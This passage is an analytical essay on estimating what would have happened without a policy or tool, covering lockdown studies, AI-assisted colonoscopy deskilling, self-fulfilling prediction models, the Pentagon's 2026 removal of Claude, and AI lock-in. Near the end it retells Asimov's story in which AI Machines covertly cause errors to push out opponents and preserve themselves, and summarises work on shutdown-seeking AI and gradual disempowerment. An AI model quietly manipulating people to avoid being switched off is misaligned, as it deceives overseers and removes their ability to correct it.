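Because Sweden did not lock down, researchers can estimate the effect of a lockdown there partly from observations instead of assumptions. *The lockdown effect* combines countries that did lock down into a "synthetic" Sweden whose epidemic matched the real one until their lockdowns began. It finds that a nine-week lockdown would have reduced Swedish deaths by about 38%. The study also cites an influential estimate that government measures cut deaths by about 95%. The two figures measure different things, since the 38% is the reduction a lockdown would have added to the effects of Sweden's existing restrictions and its people's own caution.

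*Assessing alternative indicators for Covid-19 policy evaluation, with a counterfactual for Sweden* uses a similar method and also finds a strong effect, visible within a week. It attributes the longer delay in earlier studies to how little Sweden tested at first. Both results depend on the other countries being a fair stand-in for Sweden after the date of the lockdown. Researchers can't observe whether they are, but they can check how closely those countries matched Sweden before that date.

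Estimating the effect of changing a policy's date takes less guesswork than estimating the effect of removing the policy. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* simulates England with its measures introduced a week earlier, and finds that 34,385 of about 46,400 modelled deaths would not have happened by June 1. The simulation shifts a slowdown that England actually experienced to an earlier date, but people might have complied less a week earlier, when fewer had died.

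The end of the lockdowns was also a test. The 3.1 million figure compares Europe with a Europe that never acted, so it resembles the adoption gain in the finance ministry's case. The *Nature* paper nevertheless advised governments to consider continuing their measures, which depends on what would happen if they were withdrawn. Most of western Europe then eased its lockdowns in May and June 2020, and large second waves came only in the autumn. If R had returned to 3.28, infections would have multiplied more than 40,000 times in two months, before allowing for immunity. Lifting the lockdowns therefore did not restore the conditions of early March. This does not show that the spring lockdowns were useless, because some restrictions remained and the summer weather may have helped.

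Later reviewers have been cautious. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a 2025 rapid review, found 22 studies of general lockdowns, 21 of which relied on modelling. Their authors all concluded that lockdown measures would reduce harm from COVID-19, but the reviewers say modelling cannot establish whether a measure worked, and they give the evidence a low rating.

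### One family of models as adviser and judge

Imperial researchers used a model to advise lockdowns in Report 9 and later used a different one to evaluate them. The later study adjusted fatality rates for age using a method from Report 9, and both no-policy forecasts assumed that people would not change their behaviour without government action. If that assumption was wrong, Report 9 overstated the disaster ahead and the later study overstated the disaster averted. The later estimate would then seem to confirm the earlier forecast because both contained the same error.

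DeMartino (2021), in *The specter of irreparable ignorance*, describes the general problem in economics. Economists need the right causal theory to choose the right counterfactual, but they need the right counterfactual to test that theory. They get around this only by agreeing to treat one theory as correct. DeMartino calls such counterfactuals fictions, including those about the past, but accepts that some are more dependable than others.

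The 2020 estimate was not entirely circular, because the model would have shown little or no effect if deaths had kept rising at the same pace a month after the lockdowns. The first weeks of the epidemic also showed briefly how it grew before most measures were in place. But nobody could observe how long that growth would have lasted without the measures once people became frightened.

DeMartino proposes imagining many possible worlds and looking for policies that do well enough in most of them. This approach is also useful when a model of this kind is the best evidence available. In March 2020, governments had few comparable countries to learn from, and waiting for better data meant more infections. In the illustration above, an R of 1.5 still leads to 5,800 deaths per million, or nearly 400,000 in a country the size of Britain, so strong early action made sense even if caution would have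 more than halved R. How long to keep schools closed is harder to decide, because it depends on which row is right.

In Blinder and Zandi's simulation, the rescue policies added about $6.1 trillion of output over five years, and they estimate the direct budget cost at $1.6 trillion. Even if the model overstated the effect threefold, the policies would still have added more output than they cost.

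A government may also need its estimate to persuade people who disagree with it. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, argue that predictions used to allocate public help should be able to serve as *public reasons*, which all sides can accept as a plausible basis for a decision. They recommend making a conditional prediction for each option, so that people with different values can judge the options from the same figures. Blinder and Zandi's four scenarios partly do this, since a reader who dislikes bank bailouts can look up the stimulus alone. But all four scenarios rely on the same model, so anyone who rejects its account of spending has less reason to accept any of them.

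Zezulka and Genin consider decisions about individuals, such as which unemployed workers to train. They assume, as Boeken and colleagues' condition requires, that the forecast affects outcomes only by influencing which option is chosen. But a published forecast of 510,000 deaths can frighten people into staying at home even if the government does nothing.

Imperial College London quoted Flaxman as saying "it is clear to us" that the measures had saved 3.1 million lives. According to *The coronavirus response*, the Belgian state used the research in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 people. Such a total compares all the measures with none, though few governments were choosing between those two options by then. It doesn't show whether a particular measure, such as closing schools, saved anyone.

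## Medicine: skills after an AI aid is removed, and accurate models that do harm

A health service has thousands of doctors and patients and can compare those who use a predictor with those who don't, whereas a government has only one economy to observe. Medical researchers have measured how well doctors work without an AI aid they are used to, and have worked out when a prediction model can stay accurate while harming patients.

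### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can now mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that randomly chose which days doctors would use AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the system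 arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. On days when AI was used, the rate was 25.3% (186 of 734).

Even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often in the second period than in the first. Within the second period, they found them more often with AI than without it, so that period alone would suggest that AI helped. If the first period shows how the centres would have done had they never adopted the system, the withdrawal loss is 2.9 points and the adoption gain is −3.1. The finance ministry's harmful predictor produced the same pattern. But neither difference is statistically significant, so the study does not establish that adopting AI made detection worse.

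### Objections to the study

The most obvious objection is that a heavier workload could have lowered detection without any effect from AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, raised this in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain, pointing out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues list the increase among their study's limitations. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists.

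The mix of patients also changed. The median age fell from 62 to 59, which would tend to reduce the number of adenomas, but the share of men rose, which would tend to increase it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not fully adjust for why patients had a colonoscopy, because the reason was unknown for 37% of them.

The drop was also concentrated in five of the doctors, all women, whose combined rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, about two thirds of the overall fall. The other fourteen went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. An unusually high rate in one three-month period tends to be followed by a lower one anyway, as the paper acknowledges for the two centres that started highest. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

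Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal under the same title, accepted the finding but disputed that it was a reason to use AI less. They argued that doctors who hand over one part of a task can pay more attention to the rest, and that this is unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the skills they need to work without AI. They recommended regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of performance with and without it.

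The records are a good idea because a hospital could use them to measure its withdrawal loss. But practice without AI may not be enough to maintain skills. The Polish doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period, far more than the fifth of tasks that Park, Kim and Han simulated, and their unaided rate still fell.

In its reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, the Polish team called its work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials, but did not address the workload objection.

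### Later studies: no loss, and a gain

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial in Norway with 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones. The last two columns below again use the period before AI to represent never adopting it.

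| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again | Withdrawal loss | Adoption gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | 2.9 | −3.1 |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 3.2 | 7.6 |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | −0.5 | −1.6 |

At face value, removing the AI did about as much harm in Poland as among inexperienced Norwegian doctors, although adopting it had lowered detection in Poland and raised it among the Norwegians. Only the Norwegians' gain of 7.6 points is statistically significant, and some of it may be ordinary learning, because they had almost a year more experience by the second phase.

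Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in unaided detection between the first and third phases in either group. They suggest that the Polish loss was temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, and Pedersen's is the main evidence that the loss may not last.

This explanation fits Budzyń and colleagues' suspicion that doctors became less focused when they worked without AI. Three months is a short time for doctors averaging 27.6 years' experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. An earlier experiment also found that doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on. Doctors could recover a habit of attention much faster than a forgotten skill.

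However, the Norwegian trial does not rule out a moderate loss. Its margin of error includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23% for experienced doctors. Among the inexperienced doctors, further learning could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

Another Polish study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found a gain. It followed three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations each, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. One possible reason is that frequent alerts during training taught them to inspect the bowel more carefully. Unlike the other two studies, this one has a comparison group that never used AI. But the assignment to groups was not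 random, and with three doctors in each, one or two talented individuals could produce the difference.

A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that unaided detection did not decline. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, were more troubled by another result: doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients without AI and 0.7% with it. They suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Henry and East*, answer that these percentages represent only 31 and 16 cancers, averaging about 2 cm, and that the groups probably differed in unmeasured ways. Their explanation is plausible, since a tumour of that size is hard to miss. But the exchange leaves it uncertain whether a higher detection rate means fewer deaths, and so how much any of these studies can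 show about the benefit of adopting AI.

*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review published in October, classes loss of skill as a "signal" that rests on the first Polish study alone. The review does not count the Norwegian trial, which provides some evidence against a lasting loss but little evidence about a temporary one.

### Planned days without AI and sudden failures

The 6-point drop in Poland was in unaided performance after exposure to AI. It corresponds to the fall in the ministry's own abilities in the worked case, and is only one part of the withdrawal loss. The other part is the loss of the AI's contribution, which in Poland was apparently negative.

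It also comes from planned days without AI, when the doctors knew that the system was off and had worked without it a few days earlier. A system that fails unnoticed could do more harm, because a doctor may wait for a marker that never appears. Sánchez describes experiments in which readers of medical images became much less accurate when the AI missed a cancer or gave a wrong suggestion. Permanent removal might do less harm than the Polish figures suggest, since the Norwegian doctors seem to have readjusted. In either case, the doctors could still do a colonoscopy without AI, unlike a ministry that can no longer set a budget.

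### A model that becomes more accurate by doing harm

Hospitals often judge a prediction model by how well it ranks patients, usually with a score called the *AUC*. For a model that predicts survival, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

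Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that this score can rise because a model is harming patients. In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model to predict who will survive six months and stops treating patients with poor forecasts. Those patients have fast-growing tumours, which respond best to radiotherapy.

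Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Of the patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without it. The model learns from the old records, so it forecasts survival rates of 60% and 40%, and the hospital treats only patients whose forecast is above 50%.

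With two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who came from the group with the better forecast and the share of deaths that came from the other group. Before the change, both shares are 60 of 100, so the AUC is 0.60. Afterwards, the shares are 60 of 80 and 80 of 120, so the AUC is 0.71. Using the model has caused 20 more deaths, but its AUC has risen because the patients it ranked lower now do even worse.

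A useful model can lose accuracy in the same way. Suppose a second model finds 100 people with a 40% risk of a heart attack and another 100 with a 10% risk. Doctors, who previously treated nobody, now give the first group a drug that halves their risk.

| | AUC before use | AUC in use | Effect on 200 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy model | 0.60 | 0.71 | 20 more deaths |
| Heart attack model | 0.70 | 0.60 | 20 fewer heart attacks |

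One widely used model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, scored only 0.63 when outside researchers tested it. It may simply have been a poor model, but van Amsterdam and colleagues note that a model also looks worse when doctors act successfully on its warnings.

Checking the forecasts against outcomes would help at first, because the radiotherapy model forecasts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model whose forecasts match outcomes both before and after it guides treatment has made no difference to patients, either because their treatment stayed the same or because the change in treatment had no effect.

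The warning disappears if the hospital retrains the model on recent data. The new forecasts are 60% and 20%, both correct, and the hospital keeps refusing the same patients. The model is now stable in Perdomo and colleagues' sense, because retraining it again changes nothing. The recent records contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so nobody can learn from them that treatment would have saved 20 people. King and Mertens (2023) argue in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* that self-fulfilling predictions are hard to correct, and their makers hard to hold to account, because they produce no error signal.

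The proofs cover a simple case, with two kinds of patient and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. In simulations of that case, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose scores rose, even when the treatment effects were unremarkable. They do not identify a real model that has done this, but doctors do use forecasts to decide whom to treat. For example, a score for small cell lung cancer helps them avoid treating patients who seem unlikely to benefit. American and European medicines regulators' guidance on monitoring AI after its release still concentrates on predictive performance.

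### Comparison with doctors who never had the tool

To justify adopting a tool, a hospital therefore needs to know how similar patients fare under doctors who never had it. The tool's continued accuracy isn't a sufficient reason, since the radiotherapy model also stayed accurate, and neither is the harm that would follow from removing it.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a *cluster-randomized trial*, in which some randomly chosen doctors get the tool, others do not, and researchers compare their patients' outcomes. Comparing the same hospital before and after adoption is a weak substitute because other things also change, as Poland's screening programme did.

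The trial's randomization of doctors matters because doctors who use AI some of the time may become worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues raise this concern about a combined analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 points. If the doctors working without AI had already become worse, such a trial would measure something closer to the loss from withdrawing AI than the gain from adopting it. In the Polish data, detection with AI was 2.9 points higher than detection without it over the same period, but 3.1 points lower than detection before AI was introduced.

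The same concern could apply to MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women, though its comparison is far better evidence than one hospital's accuracy record. According to Sánchez, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI, which is reassuring because it does not depend on the detection rate alone. But the trial randomized women rather than radiologists, so if the same radiologists read scans for both groups, using AI could also have affected their unaided readings.

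A health service could measure both the adoption gain and the withdrawal loss by randomly dividing clinics into three groups: one that never gets the tool, one that keeps it, and one that uses it for a year and then gives it up. The adoption gain would be the second group's results minus the first's, and the withdrawal loss would be the second's minus the third's. The service has to set aside the first group before the tool spreads, because once every clinic has used it, the nearest substitute is new doctors who train without it, like the three in Orzeszko and colleagues' comparison group.

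## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

In 2026, during a war, the American military had to give up Claude, an AI system that its staff relied on. Several people had forecast how long this would take and how much trouble it would cause, so their forecasts can be compared with the actual withdrawal.

The Pentagon used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, mainly to help with analysis, not to make forecasts. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn describes it as something like a chatbot on top of existing software, with no connection to weapons. It turned large amounts of raw intelligence into readable summaries. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) note in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the command running the Iran campaign used Claude, so some of this work was close to the fighting. Emil Michael, the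 Pentagon's chief technology officer, has hinted that the military also used such models to predict what might happen in a conflict.

The case is still relevant to forecasting systems because the harm from withdrawing a system depends on the skills and routines staff have built around it, whether it produces forecasts or summaries. Unlike in the finance ministry case, the warnings about removing Claude came from people, not from Claude.

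### How the Pentagon came to rely on one model

Anthropic met the Pentagon's security requirements for classified networks in late 2024, before any other AI company. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth $200 million each, but Claude remained the only one of their models on those networks. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) mentions one other, less advanced language model on the networks.

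A defence official told Defense One that this was because Claude was the easiest model to install on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest share of the military's cloud computing. Michael added that Anthropic's rivals put less effort into sending engineers to work alongside customers. Neither explanation involves anyone deciding that the military should depend on a single supplier.

Other software then came to depend on Claude too. The main example is the Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting made by the contractor Palantir. According to a Reuters report in Air Force Times (2026), Maven used many prompts and automated workflows that people had built with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. The Pentagon did not know how much it relied on Claude overall, and in February 2026 it was reportedly still asking its commands how much they used it.

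### The dispute and the order to stop

Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for "all lawful purposes". After American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in early January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic described the question as routine, but the Pentagon saw it as a possible threat to its access to Claude.

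In a podcast interview reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026), Michael said he worried that the software might refuse a request during the next such operation, and that he raised this with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He called it a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders, who saw that they were "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

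He told this story a week after the government ordered Claude's removal, when he had a reason to present the decision as prudent. But there is independent evidence that officials knew they were dependent. In mid-February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted an official as saying that cutting off Anthropic would require "an orderly replacement". Four days later, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that a senior official conceded that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive.

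On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for threats from foreign adversaries. Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours. The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran, which began just afterwards.

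A federal appeals court upheld the supply chain risk label on September 25, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In October, 17 former officials from both parties urged the court to reconsider (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*).

### Forecasts of what removal would involve

Before the order, people familiar with the dispute told Defense One that the military might wait three months or longer for an equally powerful model on its classified networks. Operators would have to change how they fed data into the model, rework how they shared data with intelligence agencies, and check that the replacement behaved as expected. The same people said replacing the capability could take twelve months or longer. The article doesn't explain the difference, but the first figure may be the time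 until a substitute is available and the second the time until it does everything Claude did.

The forecasts published in Air Force Times in March are mainly about recertification, the security approval software needs before it can run on a military network. One contractor said it could take months. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, put it at 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Palantir would also have to rebuild parts of Maven.

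A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple. Changing everything around it, including users' habits, was expected to take longer. People who have worked with Claude for months know which of its answers need checking. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

Officials gave shorter times. Hegseth's order allowed six months, and one defence official expected more advanced models to be widely available on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, before the summer. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, was more cautious. He said in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) that it would take more than a month just to start the transition.

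Most of these people had a stake in how long replacing Claude was expected to take. A long estimate helped Anthropic, because a supplier that is hard to replace can bargain harder. Defense One's unnamed sources may have been close to either side. Saunders knew the process well because he had helped the military adopt chatbots, but he was also a contractor in an industry that would have to do the work and might be paid for it. Palantir needed its customers to believe that Maven would keep running, so anyone close to it had a reason to call the swap simple. Officials needed a short estimate to make their threat to leave credible. The senior official who admitted that leaving would be massively disruptive was speaking against that interest, so the admission deserves more weight than most of the other forecasts.

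Expectations could also affect how long the removal took. Some Pentagon staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude, and one federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay, hoping the two sides would settle before the deadline. If enough people wait because they expect the order to be reversed, Claude stays in place longer and reversing the order becomes easier, which makes the expectation partly self-fulfilling. Hegseth's statement that the decision was final discouraged such waiting, as long as people believed him.

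### How long it took

The pace varied between services. The Marine Corps said on March 20 that it would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. In July the Air Force's research laboratory told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products by September 1, earlier than the Pentagon's own deadline, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

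On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) does not report whether the 90% is a share of systems, users or tasks, and the hardest cases may well have been left until last.

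In October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude at the start of that month, including in operations against Iran. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the BBC's report, describes Claude sorting satellite and drone images and helping to identify possible targets. Maven does this kind of work, so the sources' account is hard to reconcile with Michael's. The main platform may have switched while some units kept using Claude in their own workflows, but neither side has said so.

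If the BBC's sources are right, the removal took a little over seven months.

| Forecast | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three months or longer until an equally powerful model is available | People familiar with the dispute | Rivals still under test after three months |
| More advanced models on GenAI.mil before summer | Defence official | ChatGPT and Grok arrived on August 31 |
| Six months to hand over | Hegseth | Just over seven months |
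| 12 months or longer to replace the capability | People familiar with the dispute | Use of Claude ended after seven months, but nobody has published a test of the replacements |
| 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement | Saunders | Most classified work had moved in under seven months |

*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the two models arrived on the portal. That portal is for unclassified work, so the delay there did not directly hold up Claude's replacement on classified networks.

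The official estimates were somewhat too short, and the longest estimate was much too long. Saunders may still have been right about the usual process, because the Pentagon hurried this migration while its most senior leaders watched. A forecast based on normal procedure can't show how fast the work can go when those leaders want it done. If the prospect of an 18-month wait made officials speed up certification, the forecast helped make itself wrong, but no published account shows that this happened.

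The dates also measure compliance with the order better than they measure how much it disrupted work. An organisation can stop using a tool whenever it chooses, but the disruption depends on what its staff then do worse, more slowly or not at all. A removal that took seven months could therefore have been smooth or very disruptive.

### Whether the work got worse

No one appears to have published measurements of the quality of the military's work before and after the switch. The available evidence is what people with a stake in the matter told reporters.

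In March, one contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model available and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. An official said that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand, such as using Microsoft Excel to search large datasets. Software developers were frustrated at losing Claude Code. By September, Michael was saying that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Michael was not a neutral judge, since he had led the negotiations against Anthropic and was in charge of the move to its rivals. Nor were the people who complained in March, who had just lost a tool they liked. Speed and popularity are also poor measures of whether an intelligence summary is correct.

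Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the difference on how the Pentagon had set up GenAI.mil, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email. The comparison therefore provides evidence about the portal but little about the models that replaced Claude on classified networks.

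Because all the companies' models were getting better, users could correctly report that their tools had improved even if the tools would have improved more with Claude. Suppose, with invented scores, that Claude got 70 on a test of intelligence analysis in February and its replacement got 80 in September. If Claude's latest version would have scored 85 by then, switching lowered the September score by 5 points. The Polish colonoscopy study had the same weakness, since it also compared two periods.

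The Pentagon could have avoided this problem during the transition, when it had both Claude and the new models. It could have given analysts old cases with known answers and randomly chosen which model they used for each. It may have done so and kept the results secret.

### More suppliers, and more AI

Michael's alarm led him to contact OpenAI, bring xAI into classified work and try to get Google's model approved as well. He explained, "I need redundancy". *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’* (Jain, 2026) describes an interview in which he called it irresponsible to rely on one partner. The Pentagon signed agreements with further companies. In September he said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind its competitors.

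In the finance ministry argument, officials who might lose the predictor rely on it more. The Pentagon's officials instead looked for alternatives, as a ministry that built a fallback would. This made losing any one supplier less harmful in the future, so the warning about dependence helped prevent some of the harm it predicted.

This was easier for the Pentagon than it would be for the ministry. Three rival companies already had contracts and wanted the work, whereas a ministry that has lost its economists may need years to train new ones. Officials could also buy a second model without giving up any of the benefits of AI. Lockheed Martin, a large weapons maker, had taken this precaution before the order. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that the company told the Associated Press it expected "minimal impacts" because no part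 of its work depended on a single language model supplier.

But the alarm better explains why the Pentagon brought in OpenAI than why it removed Claude. An official who only wanted redundancy would have kept Claude and added the others. The Pentagon removed Claude because the two sides could not agree on limits, despite an internal warning that this would be massively disruptive.

The new suppliers may also all refuse the same request, which was the risk that had alarmed Michael. OpenAI sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and amended its agreement after a backlash. One of its senior engineers resigned over the same concerns.

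Meanwhile, the military came to rely more on AI overall. By September, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems, the Pentagon's AI chief said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Later that month, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that more than 100,000 people were using it. The Marine Corps was widening its own access in October. One official told Vincent that staff had to run a piece of work through AI before they could bring it into the office.

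Invented numbers can illustrate how these two trends interact. Suppose that each year a supplier has a 10% chance of becoming unavailable and Maven itself has a 2% chance of a long failure. With one supplier, the chance of losing AI on Maven is 1 − 0.9 × 0.98, or 11.8%. With three suppliers that fail independently, it is 1 − 0.999 × 0.98, or 2.1%, and nearly all of that remaining risk comes from the platform they share. If the military also retires its older systems, and the harm from a complete loss grows to more than 5.6 times its earlier level, the average harm per year is higher than it was with one supplier.

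Nobody knows how large that harm would be, because the Pentagon replaced one AI system with others and never had to work without any. The only evidence of how staff would manage without AI comes from the tasks they went back to doing in Excel, which were a small part of the work. The military also had months of notice and could use Claude while it prepared. The sudden refusal that Michael feared in the middle of an operation did not happen. An exercise with Maven switched off would give a better estimate, and it would be easiest while some staff still remember how to use the systems that Maven replaced.

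## The scenario of a society that cannot drop its AI systems

The Pentagon could drop Claude because other companies' models could replace it. In the most serious version of the dependence argument, a whole society relies on AI so heavily that stopping it would be a disaster, and people keep it running even after they find good reasons to stop.

### Machines that preserve themselves "for us"

Isaac Asimov described a society that cannot drop its AI systems in "The Evitable Conflict", a 1950 story set in 2052. Four computers called the Machines, one for each region of the Earth, plan the world economy. They may not harm humanity or let it come to harm by doing nothing. Engineers can no longer check their work, because people built them in ten steps, using each computer brain to design a more complicated one.

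Small errors have begun to appear, such as a surplus of steel and a canal that is two months late. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are ignoring the Machines' instructions so that people will lose faith in the Machines. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin disagrees. She asks Byerley what is most likely to cause future economic harm, and he reluctantly answers that destroying the Machines would. Calvin thinks the Machines have reached the same conclusion, so "their first care, therefore, is to preserve themselves, for us". Her theory is that they caused the errors on purpose so that their opponents would lose their positions.

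The words "for us" are important because the Machines protect themselves out of a duty to prevent harm to people, who would suffer without them. They never warn anyone. When Byerley's staff ask about the steel, the Machine replies only that "the matter admits of no explanation". The finance ministry's loop needed officials to act on a warning, whereas these Machines quietly remove the people who might switch them off.

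Ignoring the Machines does not help either, because they adjust for disobedience. If a factory manager always makes 10% less than instructed, the Machine can get 90 tonnes by setting a target of 100. Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster adjusted for people's reactions in the same way.

Calvin admits that her theory is a guess. One regional official is sure that his region isn't dependent at all and tells Byerley, "We could do without it, if we had to," though nobody in the story has tried.

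### What makes a system hard to switch off

Some obstacles to switching off an AI system are technical. It may run in many places at once, copy itself, or do its damage before anyone notices. Dependence is an obstacle even when the off switch works, because people choose not to use it. Everyone whose income, safety or comfort relies on the system has a reason to oppose a shutdown, and they can argue for waiting more easily when the danger is uncertain. People who think of an AI as a friend may resist even if they don't need it.

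Lost skills are one obstacle to people taking over from AI systems. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that designers may also leave out the equipment people would need. An industrial plant may have no manual controls, and a self-driving car may have no steering wheel, in which case retraining the driver would not help.

In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Kim, Lee and colleagues call the inability to drop AI systems *AI lock-in* and argue that it has already begun. They say people lose skills and the ability to manage by themselves, and society becomes vulnerable if AI stops working or an attacker takes control of it. They see this happening to individuals, societies and nations, and warn that service outages or international conflict could make it much worse.

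The paper's argument draws on detailed scenarios, ranging from one person's fading skills to the failure of national infrastructure. Scenarios can show how harm might spread, but not how likely it is. The paper also gives separate guidance for each level, which makes sense because the remedies differ. A person can practise working without AI, but only a government or a utility company can ensure that the power grid has manual controls.

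Dependence would be a problem even with an AI that tried to switch itself off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers an AI with this goal, running inside a software enclosure that stops it from succeeding. If the AI became powerful enough to break out, it would shut itself down instead of doing something worse. But the enclosure might work so well that people came to depend on the AI, perhaps for their survival. If a widely publicised discovery then let the AI shut itself down, people might not be able to go back to an earlier version, because it could use the same discovery to shut down too.

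### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how a society could lose control of its future without any AI trying to take over. It argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well because these systems depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. People also influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting companies, but Kulveit and colleagues think that being needed may matter more.

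According to the cited figures, consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and pay for work has stayed at about 60% of output for over a century. If AI does most of the work, less money reaches workers, and firms have less reason to make what workers want. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to faster rivals.

Expectations can speed this up. If people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer of them train for it and employers spend less on teaching it, so AI takes over sooner. The prediction could therefore fulfill itself even in work that well-trained people would have kept.

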